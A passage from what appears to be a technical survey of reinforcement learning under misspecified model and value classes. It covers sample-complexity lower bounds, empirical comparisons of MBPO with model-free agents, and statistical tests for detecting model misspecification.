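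Despite these flaws, the added loss helps a great deal in practice. In the 2025 experiments, IterVAML's loss was stable without it, contrary to the earlier λ-AC result, but achieved only trivial performance on the humanoid. Voelcker and colleagues also compared the combined losses with the consistency loss alone on three simulated running tasks. With full-sized networks, the value-aware terms helped only on the hardest task, a running humanoid. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss clearly helped on the other two, while IterVAML's suffered more from the reduced capacity, which the researchers attribute to the lack of real rewards in its value targets. Because adding a value-aware loss never did any harm, they conclude that it is always preferable in deterministic environments, which is a strong claim to base on three tasks with eight runs each.

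## How much data does an approximately correct class require?

A supervised learner can come close to the best linear predictor from a moderate number of examples, even if no linear predictor is correct. Suppose some weighted sum of $d$ features predicts every label to within $\varepsilon$. According to Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, the mean squared error of a least-squares fit to $n$ examples is then of order

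$$\frac{d}{n}+\varepsilon^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term toward zero but not the second, which comes from misspecification. With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a million examples bring the total to about 0.02, ignoring constants.

A reinforcement learner has no such guarantee. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if its class is accurate to within a small error everywhere. Most of the results below concern classes of value functions or policies. For dynamics models, the answer depends on the error measure.

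### One prize behind 550 billion doors

A robot walks through a building in which the corridor forks 39 times, so it ends at one of $2^{39}$ doors, or about 550 billion. One door has a prize worth 1 behind it, and the rest have nothing. The robot has a complete map, but it can open only one door per episode. Finding an empty room doesn't help it choose among the remaining doors, so it will need hundreds of billions of episodes to find the prize.

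*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses this as its hard case and adds features that seem to help. Each place in the building gets a vector of $d$ numbers with length 1, and any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Random vectors work if $d$ is large enough. A linear function with the prize door's vector as its weights equals 1 at the prize door and is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 at every other door, so it is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The same construction works at every earlier fork and for every policy, because only one place at each stage leads to the prize.

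The class therefore contains an excellent approximation, but the robot can't find it without knowing where the prize is. The vectors are the same wherever the prize is, so the robot can't use them to locate it.

In general, let an episode have $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, and let $|\mathcal{S}|$ be the number of states. Du and colleagues prove that there are environments in which linear functions of the features approximate every policy's values to within $\varepsilon$, yet any algorithm needs at least on the order of

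$$\min\left\{|\mathcal{S}|,\;2^H,\;e^{d\varepsilon^2/16}\right\}$$

episodes to find, with probability 0.9, a policy within 1/2 of the optimum. They prove the same bound for classes of models, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear to within $\varepsilon$. The bound becomes exponential in $H$ once $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$.

With 10,000 features, 40 steps and enough states, the bound gives about 500 episodes for an error of 0.1 and about $7\times10^{10}$ for an error of 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because the bound omits a constant factor and the 16 in the exponent is cautious. For example, the formula gives 1.3 million episodes at an error of 0.15, but 10,000 features are enough to assign nearly perpendicular vectors to a trillion places, and finding the prize among that many would take far more episodes than that.

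The bound holds even when the agent knows the transitions, so a perfect dynamics model would not help. The robot's difficulty does not come from ordinary supervised learning either. The prediction "no door has a prize" has a very low average error because it is wrong about only one door in 550 billion, but the robot needs to be right about that door. Du and colleagues suggest that the problem is that the agent does not know on which distribution to minimise its error.

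### How informative are the features?

Du and colleagues argue that their example is not unusual, because almost any choice of random features produces it. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, draw the opposite lesson, arguing that the lower bound applies to features that someone can choose without knowing anything about the rewards, and that such features can't be informative.

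Van Roy and Dong study a simpler problem, in which the agent makes a single choice among $N$ options. With $d$ uninformative features, the error $\varepsilon$ can be as low as $\sqrt{8\ln N/d}$, which is about 0.11 for a million options and 10,000 features. An error of 0.11 in that setting is therefore no evidence that the features are useful, but a much smaller error is, because uninformative features could not achieve it for every possible position of the prize. Van Roy and Dong prove that if $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is at most 1/100, an agent can find an option within 1/4 of the best in a number of trials roughly proportional to $d$. They chose 1/100 for simplicity, and the result also holds for somewhat larger values. Neither of their bounds covers the wide range of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ between those values and the $\sqrt{8\ln N}$ that uninformative features can achieve.

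Lattimore and colleagues show what an agent can achieve if it accepts a larger loss. Their method queries a small set of options, chosen to cover the directions in feature space, and fits a linear function by least squares. The prediction for an untried option is then a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each reward may be off the best linear function by $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case these errors all push the prediction the same way. A good choice of queries keeps the sum of the absolute weights to at most $\sqrt{2d}$. As a result, the option that looks best is within

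$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt{2d}\right)$$

of the true best, however many options there are.

With 100 features accurate to within 0.01, about 630 noiseless queries are enough to find an option within 0.30 of the best. For a tolerance barely above 0.01, some sets of features require at least 118,000 queries. The bounds leave a wide gap between these cases, since the lower bound is only 11 for a tolerance of 0.02.

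The factor $\sqrt d$ means that a larger class can give a worse guarantee. Suppose a designer replaces the 100 features with 10,000 that are accurate to within 0.002. The approximation error falls by a factor of five, but the bound on the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.57. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, note that added complexity can hurt even with infinite data, so the cause is not overfitting.

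For reinforcement learning, Lattimore and colleagues assume that the features approximate the values of all policies to within $\varepsilon$ and that the agent has a simulator of the true environment, which it can start in any state. The agent estimates its current policy's values at a few well-chosen state-action pairs, extends them to all others by least squares, switches to the actions that look best, and repeats. The final policy loses at most an amount of order

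$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

using about $d/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ samples. With 100 features, an error of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is of order 1 out of a maximum return of 10, after about a trillion samples. This is an enormous improvement on exponential growth, but it is not yet a practical guarantee.

### When the model is approximately right

The lower bound for models depends on a lenient measure of error, which only requires each transition probability to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A model can meet this requirement without predicting any of the correct next states. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the model instead predicts 1,000 other states, also with equal probability. No probability is off by more than 0.001, but the two distributions don't overlap, so the simulation lemma would give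 no useful guarantee.

Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the error is small in total variation, earlier algorithms still work with polynomially many samples. The theorem therefore does not show that learning to plan requires exponentially many samples when the class contains a model close to the truth in the sense the simulation lemma requires.

Such a model also makes every policy's values approximately linear. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, quote a result that a total-variation error of $\zeta$ in the transitions and an error of $\zeta$ in the rewards put the values within $2H\zeta$ of a linear function. Their own result concerns regret, the total return that an agent loses over all its episodes compared with an optimal policy. Earlier bounds for misspecified linear models contain a term that grows in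 proportion to $\zeta$ times the number of episodes, so the agent may go on losing return forever. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total can instead stay finite if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\zeta<\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt d\,H^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero action gap.

The condition is strict, requiring an error below about 0.0001 with 100 features, 10 steps and a gap of 0.1. The bound on total regret is then of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$, or $10^{12}$. Regret is at most 10 per episode, so the bound improves on the trivial one only after about 100 billion episodes.

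The $\sqrt d$ factor would be hard to avoid even with a perfect dynamics model. A problem with a single choice has no dynamics to model, but an agent with misspecified rewards must still search among many options, which is the problem Lattimore and colleagues analyse.

### Exactly right values are not enough

If the transitions and rewards are exactly linear in known features, polynomially many samples are enough. A Bellman update of any function gives a linear function, so each step of planning stays inside the class of linear functions. Realizability, which requires only that the class contain the optimal value function, is a weaker assumption because the functions the agent computes on the way to the optimum may lie outside the class.

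In 2020, Weisz and colleagues showed that learning under this weaker assumption can still require exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. Their environment has exponentially many actions, and the gap in value between the best action and the rest is exponentially small. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a larger gap helps with a simulator, but an agent that has to start every episode at the beginning can still need exponentially many samples.

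| Besides an exactly linear optimal value function, the problem has | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Exponential | Exponential |
| A constant action gap | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Deterministic transitions and rewards | Polynomial | Polynomial |

In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent has to find one special action. The rewards for the other actions don't depend on which action is special, and at each step the agent has at least an even chance of entering a state where it can learn nothing more. The rewards at the final step would reveal the special action, but the chance of reaching that step at least halves with each step added to the episode. An agent that doesn't reach it has to guess. With a simulator, the agent can solve the problem by starting at the final step.

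The example becomes difficult only when there are many features. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 32 actions for 1,000 features and about $10^{15}$ actions for 10,000. An agent with a few hundred features might still face a different kind of hard problem, but this example is not evidence of that.

The last row of the table also shows how misspecification makes learning harder. The robot's building is deterministic, so the robot could learn efficiently if linear functions of the features represented the optimal values exactly. If the best linear approximation has a small error, the robot may need exponentially many episodes.

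### Conditions that make the problem easier

The lower bounds cover problems in which every feature can matter a little. If only $k$ of the $d$ features matter, the agent can search over small sets of features. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) uses such a search to remove the factor $\sqrt d$. If the optimal value function is within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of $k$ features at each step, the paper's algorithm finds a policy that loses about $2H\varepsilon$, plus terms that more data and a finer search can reduce.

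Solving the last step first and working backwards fails because estimating every option's value can double the approximation error at each of the $H$ steps, multiplying it by $2^H$ overall. Du, Yang and Wang instead keep a separate list of candidate functions for each step and discard a candidate when it is inconsistent with the steps that follow.

The number of samples contains the factor $d^k$, so the method is polynomial only for a fixed, small $k$. For two relevant features out of 10,000, 40 steps, and a precision of 0.001 in both the search and the estimates, the formula gives about $10^{25}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The remaining factor of $H$ in the loss is also unavoidable up to logarithms. Even if the agent is given a single function accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the environment can contain many rewards of size $\varepsilon$, each at the end of its own stretch of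 the episode, and the function can omit all of them.

Smoothness can help for a similar reason, because it limits how far an error in one place spreads. Maran and Szepesvári study kernel methods, which predict an option's reward from those of similar options. In the general bound for a fixed data set, the misspecification error is multiplied by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ plays the role of the number of features. They show that for some kernels with one-dimensional inputs, this factor is only logarithmic. In a typical case with regularisation strength $10^{-6}$, it falls from about 30 to about 14, again ignoring constants. With two-dimensional inputs, the logarithm is cubed, giving a factor of about 2,600, so the bound improves only when regularisation is extremely weak. When the agent chooses its own queries, a different method removes the extra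 factor except for logarithmic terms. All these results concern the rewards of single choices and do not cover learned dynamics.

Coverage is another way out. In the robot's building, no data distribution can cover every policy well. Whatever the distribution, some door receives at most one visit in 550 billion, so the policy that goes there has a coverage factor of at least 550 billion. But if an existing data set happens to include the prize door in 1% of its episodes, the robot will probably find the prize within a few hundred of them. Du, Yang and Wang report that Amortila and colleagues (2024) also achieved a loss of order $H\varepsilon$, for environments with good coverability. This means that some distribution covers all the policies well, even if the agent doesn't know which one. (Jiang's exponential example is different, because there the data covered every real state and the loss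 ignored the states.)

Coverage matters most when the agent can't collect more data. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) says that learning from a fixed data set with a misspecified class is poorly understood and that existing guarantees assume exact realizability. The second claim is too strong, since Ross and Bagnell's bound allows a misspecified model class. However, their bound is very loose, and it does not establish how approximation error, limited data and poor coverage together affect the best possible method.

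The rewards may also happen to lead the agent to the right choice despite the class's errors, as in the earlier example with two options. Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for whether this will happen with a linear class. For a class with $d$ parameters, the test is to fit the parameters exactly to the true rewards of each set of $d$ options whose features are linearly independent. If every resulting function picks the best option, so does every least-squares fit, however often the agent has tried each option.

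Suppose a class predicts rewards of $3\theta$, $2\theta$ and $\theta$ for three options whose true rewards are 20, 18 and 1. Fitting each option alone gives $\theta=6.7$, 9 and 1. All three values are positive, so every fit correctly ranks the first option highest. If the third reward is −1 instead, fitting it alone gives $\theta=-1$, and the third option looks best because its predicted loss is the smallest. An agent that has tried the first option once and the third more than 60 times will choose the third, and without further exploration it will never switch.

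When the test succeeds, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard algorithms have a total regret that grows only like the square root of the number of choices, so the average loss goes to zero. This holds for the unmodified algorithms and for misspecification of any size. They also give a condition under which fitted Q-iteration, which learns values by repeated regression, finds a nearly optimal policy in problems with many steps. But the test requires the true rewards, so an agent can't use it in advance to decide whether to trust its class. The test may also have to check up to $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets for a problem with 1,000 options and 10 parameters. These results concern rewards and values, and they don't establish when a badly misspecified dynamics model would be equally harmless.

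### Competing with the best policy in the class

An agent could instead search directly for a good policy, without learning a model or values, but this can also be inefficient. For linear policies, Du and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{2^H,2^d\}$ episodes, even when the class contains the optimal policy and that policy separates the best action from the others by a clear margin. If the agent can watch an expert follow the optimal policy, polynomially many demonstrations are enough, because they show the agent the states that matter, which it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

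*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) drops the assumption that the policy class contains an optimal policy. The agent only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in its class, so representational bias doesn't count against it. In supervised learning, a learner can achieve this goal whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a class can label examples. Li looks for a similar measure for reinforcement learning.

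With a simulator, the amount of data required is determined by a quantity that Li calls spanning capacity. This is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at one step of any deterministic environment. A class with only two policies, "always turn left" and "always turn right", has a spanning capacity of at most 2. This class is easy to learn with in the robot's building because the robot can try both policies and keep the better one, although neither is likely to find the prize. The class of all policies can reach every door, but its spanning capacity grows exponentially with the number of forks.

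Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough for efficient learning, but Li proves that efficient learning is possible if the policy class also has a further structural property. Li also constructs a problem with good coverability in which any algorithm that knows only the policy class needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. Methods that learn value functions can use good coverability, but they need a class that represents those values.

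## Do model-based agents end up worse than model-free ones?

The asymptotic gap is the difference in return between a model-based and a model-free agent once both have stopped improving. Suppose two couriers learn from the same records, in which a tenth of the attempts cross the ice. The model-based courier uses one slip probability for all routes, so it takes the ice and earns 5 on average. The model-free courier keeps a separate estimate for each route, so it takes the path and earns 7.91. The gap is 2.91, and more records of the same kind will not close it.

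The model-based courier might still learn faster at first. Asymptotic performance is separate from sample efficiency, which is the return an agent reaches after a given number of real interactions, and from the return it reaches with a given amount of computation. Most published comparisons stop after a fixed number of steps, so they measure the asymptotic gap only if both learning curves have levelled off by then.

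### The plateau

PETS, the planning method that Lambert and colleagues used, dates from 2018 and raised hopes that the gap could be closed. Its ensemble of networks represents both the environment's randomness and the model's uncertainty from limited data, and Janner and colleagues credit this with making model-based learning competitive in final performance. By 2019, however, researchers had named a common failure the dynamics bottleneck. *Planning with Exploration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a plateau at a local optimum, where more data does not improve performance. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the same year, gives the usual view of the time, that learned models tend to need less data but lead to worse final performance.

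A misspecified model class would produce such a plateau, but so would other problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the estimated reward of whole trajectories. They argue that more exploration reduces these errors, and report that adding exploration to the planner alleviated the plateau. This is consistent with too little data in the right places, but it does not rule out a model class that is too small. More balanced data likewise led the courier with one shared slip probability to take the right route, although its model class was as misspecified as before.

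A short planning horizon is another possible cause. PETS learns no policy and plans directly with its model. If a planner looks 30 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and ignores everything later, it counts only $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26%, of the value of a steady stream of rewards. Even a perfect model would not fix this. The planner needs a longer horizon or a value function that estimates the rewards beyond it.

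### MBPO closes the gap on one set of tasks

MBPO has such a value function because it uses a model-free algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), to learn a policy and a critic from its short rollouts. SAC alone is therefore a natural baseline.

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with SAC, PETS and three other algorithms on simulated robots, with five runs of each. They used the full 1,000-step tasks, whereas some earlier model-based work had used shortened ones. MBPO learned much faster than the best model-free algorithms and reached similar final performance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. PETS had difficulty with tasks that, like Ant, have many state variables.

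MBPO also makes 20 to 40 training updates per real step, more than SAC can usually make without becoming unstable. To test whether the model itself was helping, the researchers gave SAC a similar number of updates on Hopper but no model data. SAC learned only marginally faster and did not match MBPO.

The comparison looks less favourable to MBPO in computing time. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) cites a measurement of about 0.6 seconds per step for the original MBPO code on similar tasks. At that rate, 300,000 steps take 50 hours.

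### The same agent on another set of tasks

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on tasks from OpenAI Gym. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar robots and uses the same physics engine, MuJoCo, yet MBPO does far worse there. By late 2024, other papers had cited MBPO about a thousand times, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that reported testing it on the Control Suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks, with six runs per task, single-step rollouts and the same settings throughout.

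MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task. On six of the fifteen Control Suite tasks, however, it never improved on a randomly initialised policy, while SAC learned normally. A later paper by the same researchers counts seven such tasks. ALM, which plans in a latent space and builds on a different model-free algorithm, showed the same pattern. The researchers' conclusion that model-generated data made learning worse on all fifteen tasks is too strong, since they also describe tasks on which MBPO was as sample-efficient as SAC.

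The models on the Control Suite were poor even on their own training data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of each prediction error by the size of the true target, so a model that predicted zero for everything would score 100%. On Gym, this ratio settled well below 25%. It settled above 25% on the failed Control Suite tasks, and above 100% on the two that use the one-legged hopper.

They then changed one part of MBPO at a time.

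| Change | Result on the Control Suite |
|---|---|
| 174 combinations of model size, learning rate and other settings, tried on one or two tasks | No consistent improvement, although some models became more accurate |
| Resetting the model's weights periodically | No improvement |
| Normalising the critic's layers | Less extreme value estimates, but still no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Resetting the policy and critic periodically | Better than ordinary SAC on two tasks, but worse on most tasks than SAC with the same resets |
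| Replacing the learned model with the simulator | Learning on tasks where MBPO had failed, but no consistent advantage over SAC on four of six tasks |

The last test is the most informative about misspecification. Every transition in it is correct, so the remaining shortfall must come from how MBPO uses its data, not from a misspecified model. The part of the shortfall that disappeared did come from model error, but not necessarily from misspecification, because replacing the model also removes errors caused by too little data or poor training. The first test suggests that network size was not the main problem, since even models with four times the usual number of units per layer did not help, but those runs lasted only 50,000 to 200,000 steps.

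Planner exploitation doesn't explain the failures well either. An agent that exploits its model's errors should overestimate its returns, but Janner and colleagues found that on Gym, returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns. On many of the failed Control Suite tasks, MBPO's critic predicted returns near zero or as low as −100 million, although rewards there are never negative. On the four-legged robot tasks, however, the model data made the critic's overestimates worse.

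### Two repairs to the model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil called the gap fundamental in their first paper, but a year later they removed most of it with two small changes. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they first studied the model separately from the agent. They trained SAC on a task in which a humanoid robot must stand up, then gradually fed the recorded transitions to MBPO's model, so that a failing policy could not spoil the data.

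The model predicted rewards close to zero even though the recorded rewards were much higher. MBPO's network predicts the next state and the reward together, and on this task the two have very different scales, so the reward has little influence on training. By default, 95% of each training batch comes from the model, so the false rewards far outnumber the real ones, and the critic learns to assign a low value to every action. Rescaling each target to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 corrected the predicted rewards and let the agent learn.

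Strictly, this failure is a problem of optimization rather than objective mismatch or misspecification, though it resembles mismatch because a quantity that matters for control counts for little in training. The network's last layer can undo the rescaling, so the model class is essentially unchanged. If the model also learns its own variances, as MBPO's does, rescaling a target adds the same constant to every model's log-likelihood, so the most likely model stays the same, apart from the effect of any limits on the weights or variances. Rescaling makes that model easier for gradient descent to find.

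The second change was to make the model predict the next state directly. MBPO's original model predicts the difference between one state and the next, which usually helps because most state variables change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the predicted variance very high. The switch lowered the variance, and the policy improved further.

Neither change was enough by itself. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks it had previously failed (three with the humanoid and two with a four-legged robot) and did as well as before on six Gym tasks. The main results use six runs per task. The evidence for the causes is weaker, since the plots of predicted rewards and variances each show one representative run and the tests of each change alone used three runs.

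Doubling the width of the model's hidden layers to 400 units helped further on some tasks. The researchers report in the main text that the gains were larger on the four-legged robot, but in the appendix they report that only the humanoid tasks improved. Larger models had not helped before the repairs, so capacity may have started to matter only once training worked.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two descendants of MBPO that use disagreement within the ensemble to screen the model's data. M2AC keeps the half of the simulated transitions with the least disagreement and lowers their rewards more where the networks disagree more. MACURA can reject every simulated transition. On the humanoid standing task, both methods failed with the original model and learned with the repaired one. Networks can agree on a wrong prediction if they are all trained in the same faulty way or are all too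 small. The researchers did not tune either method extensively for the new task.

### A sensor that the model can't represent

The two hopper tasks still failed after the repairs, and there is direct evidence of misspecification in these tasks. One of the hopper's observations is a contact force, which jumps when the foot touches the ground. The model gives each next state a Gaussian distribution with a single peak and treats the variables as independent. Near a landing, the plausible readings are "no contact" and "strong contact", so a single peak can only fit one of them or spread over the values in between.

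When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the contact reading from the observations, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on standing but not on hopping. This comes close to isolating misspecification, because the model class represents the contact reading badly. But removing an observation also changes what the policy can respond to, so a cleaner test would keep the contact reading and let the model predict a distribution with several peaks.

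In the earlier simulator test, MBPO did worse than SAC on the hopper tasks even with perfect predictions. The sensor therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall.

Features of the task outside the robot's physics can matter too. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe an earlier experiment on Gym's Hopper that removed only the conditions for ending an episode early. MBPO then failed, while ALM still learned. But early termination doesn't account for the whole difference between the suites, because MBPO does fairly well on the Control Suite's walking robot, whose episodes don't end early either.

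The Acrobot experiment by Abbas and colleagues is still the clearest test of misspecification among comparisons with model-free agents, because they changed only the size of the dynamics network.

### A model-free agent that learns to predict

Some agents that learn from simulated experience avoid MBPO's failures. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts in a latent space, performs very well on the Control Suite. TD-MPC2 also does well across different kinds of task with the same hyperparameters. The strongest competitor to these agents is a model-free method that uses much of the same training procedure.

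Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the benefit of learning a model lies in the representation it produces. Their agent, MR.Q, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation into a code, then combines the code with an action.
2. A linear layer predicts the reward, the next code and whether the episode ends. The encoder learns by making these predictions over short stretches of recorded play.
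3. A value function and a policy learn from the codes by ordinary model-free methods.

MR.Q never plans with its predictions or trains on simulated transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on 118 environments, covering Gym, the Control Suite with either physical measurements or camera images, and Atari games. With the same hyperparameters throughout, it was competitive with specialised and general-purpose agents. It also ran much faster on Gym's half-cheetah, at about 1,900 frames per second, compared with 236 for DreamerV3 and 27 for TD-MPC2. On Atari, it had 4.4 million parameters, while DreamerV3 had 187 million.

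No agent performs best on every benchmark. Summarizing these results, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe MR.Q as the strongest method overall for continuous control. But TD7, a model-free agent that also learns by predicting future codes, outperforms it on Gym, and DreamerV3, which has a much larger network, outperforms it on Atari. The Atari comparison covers only 10 million interactions, so it doesn't show which agent would eventually perform better with more training. In 2026, *World Models* listed fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

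These results show that an agent can do well without using a learned model to choose actions. They don't rule out a benefit from planning, because MR.Q also differs from DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in its size and in how it learns values. They also don't isolate the effect of misspecification, because a flawed prediction can still affect MR.Q through the codes it learns, even though the agent never uses that prediction to plan.

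### When the model and the value function have the same flaws

Fujimoto and colleagues motivate MR.Q with a theorem about a simple case in which the asymptotic gap is exactly zero. Let $z$ be a list of features of a state and action, and $z'$ the features of the next state and action under a fixed policy. A model-based learner fits rewards and next features by least squares:

$$r\approx z^\top w_r,\qquad z'^\top\approx z^\top W.$$

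Adding up the predicted rewards gives a value of $z^\top w$, where

$$w=w_r+\gamma Ww_r+\gamma^2W^2w_r+\dots,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=w_r+\gamma Ww,$$

provided the sum converges. A model-free learner with the same features adjusts $w$ until its temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated with the features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,(z^\top w-r-\gamma z'^\top w)\big]=0.$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ turns this into $w=w_r+\gamma Ww$, which is the model-based equation again.

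The proof does not assume that the features are adequate, so if they are misspecified, both learners reach the same wrong values. A gap can appear only when the two agents can represent different things or learn from different data, or when training fails to reach the solution. The two couriers, for example, differ in what they can represent.

The theorem covers evaluating one policy with linear functions, so it doesn't apply directly to MR.Q. MR.Q uses a nonlinear value function, and it predicts the next state's code instead of $z'$ so that its targets don't depend on the policy.

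### When a model should win

Values can also be much harder to represent than dynamics. Suppose a robot reads a gauge that shows a number $x$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the reading changes to

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if }x<1/2,\\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot can take a payment of 0.5 now, or wait ten steps and receive whatever the gauge then shows, without discounting. The rule for the gauge is two straight lines, and a model that can represent it can learn it from a few transitions. But each step doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph of the final reading against the first. After ten steps the graph has 1,024 pieces, and the best choice changes 1,024 times as the first reading $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

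A model-based robot can apply the rule ten times and choose correctly. If all starting readings are equally likely, it earns 0.625 on average. A model-free robot has to learn the value of waiting directly from $x$. A network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each of which can add one bend, needs at least 1,023 of them to represent this value exactly. A robot that can't tell the pieces apart earns only 0.5, however much data it has. Here the model-free agent has the misspecified class. (A deeper network could manage with far fewer units by applying the rule once per layer, but it would have to discover the rule from the final payments.)

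In the ten rooms with doors and displays, the advantage was reversed because an accurate model also had to predict the display.

The robot with the gauge has an advantage only if its model is almost exactly right, because the rule that makes the values complicated also doubles small errors at every step. If the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$, the error after ten steps can be as large as $1{,}023\,\epsilon$. With a one-step error of 0.001, the prediction could be anywhere on the gauge. With a one-step error of 0.0001, the prediction is off by at most about 0.1, so the robot can choose wrongly only when the final reading is within about 0.1 of the 0.5 it could have taken. It still earns at least 0.61 on average in that case.

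## Can misspecification be detected from data?

The obvious check on a dynamics model is its log loss, the average negative log-likelihood, on transitions held out from training. In expectation, this loss is the environment's own entropy plus the model's KL divergence from the truth. Only the divergence measures the model's error, and the learner can't isolate it without knowing the entropy. If the loss on a yes-or-no outcome is 0.69 nats, the outcome may be as random as a fair coin flip, so that no model could predict it better, or it may follow a simple rule that the model has missed. The robot in the ten rooms has this loss on the doors if it learns the display, although a mark on the wall determines which door leads on. The encoder that drops the lamp's colour in Jiang's argument gets its low loss from the same ambiguity.

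Held-out loss can still rank two models, because the data's entropy is the same for both. On the courier's original data, the model with one slip probability has an expected loss of 0.405 nats, and the model with two has 0.362. The first model's divergence from the truth is therefore at least 0.043 nats, and larger if the second model is also wrong.

If the tester can reset the environment, repeating an action from the same state shows whether the outcome is random or follows a fixed rule. Two trials will differ half the time if the outcome depends on a fair coin flip, and never if it follows a fixed rule. Most robots can't return to exactly the same state, so testers instead look for patterns in the model's errors that pure randomness would not produce.

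### Errors within subsets of states

A residual is the difference between an observed outcome and the model's prediction. In the two-room example, the fitted probability of a successful jump is 0.82, while the true probabilities are 0.9 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 2. Suppose the data contain 900 jumps from room 1 and 100 from room 2. Over all 1,000 jumps, the model predicts 820 successes and 820 occur, because a single probability fitted by maximum likelihood always matches the observed total.

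The error appears when the tester checks each room separately. For the 100 room-2 jumps, the model predicts 82 successes, but only 10 occur. If the model were right, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.82\times0.18}\approx3.8$, so the result is nearly 19 standard deviations too low. In room 1, the model predicts 738 successes and 810 occur, which is about 6 standard deviations too high.

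The test finds an error only if the error differs between the chosen groups. Sorting the jumps by time of day would not reveal the error if both rooms were equally common at all hours. Trying many groupings also produces false positives. Among 1,000 independent groups, about 46 will be more than two standard deviations off by chance, even if the model is perfect. A tester can guard against this by choosing the groups using one half of the data and testing them on the other.

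Residuals can also have the right average and spread even when the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose the hopper's contact sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model predicts a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Every reading falls at the 16th or 84th percentile of the prediction. Under a correct model of a continuous quantity, readings would spread evenly over all percentiles, so a histogram of percentiles would show the problem.

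### Does the past still help?

One can test the Markov property by adding earlier states and actions to the inputs of a flexible predictor and checking whether its held-out loss falls. If it does, the recorded state omits information that helps predict the next state, and no model that uses only that state can be right, however large its network. In Ross and Bagnell's helicopter task, for example, the controls took effect one step late, so knowing the previous control would have improved the predictions.

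Suppose a path is icy on half of all days. The robot slips with probability 0.5 on icy days and 0.1 on the others, but it can't observe whether a day is icy. A model with a slip probability of 0.3 is right on average, and grouping the attempts by any recorded variable shows no error. But the model predicts two slips in a row 9% of the time, and they happen 13% of the time. With about 460 pairs of attempts, each pair from a different day, this difference would typically be three standard deviations.

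The test can't detect influences from further back than the history it includes. It also can't show that a particular model is right. In the two-room example, the state includes the room, so history doesn't improve predictions from the full state. The environment passes the test, but the model that uses one probability for both rooms is still wrong.

### Telling model data from real data

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from ones that the model generates for the same states and actions. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

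$$\tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV is the average total-variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions. The environment's entropy doesn't appear in this formula. If the outcome really is a fair coin, no classifier can beat 50%. If the model has missed a rule, the best classifier is right 75% of the time, because every real outcome obeys the rule and half of the model's outcomes break it. In the two-room example, the best accuracy is 57% over all the data and 86% in room 2 alone.

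Small model errors are easier to detect from whole rollouts than from single transitions. If the model and the real environment differ by a total-variation distance of 0.01 at every step, the best possible test can tell them apart with 50.5% accuracy from a single transition, but its accuracy can reach 82% from a rollout of 100 steps. To get the comparison data, the tester has to run the same policy in the real environment.

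A classifier trained to tell real transitions from model-generated ones may do no better than chance because its own hypothesis class is too limited to detect the difference. If it does succeed, the difference it found may be irrelevant to the task, such as a landing predicted a centimetre too far or the impossible states in a value-equivalent model.

### Learning curves that level off

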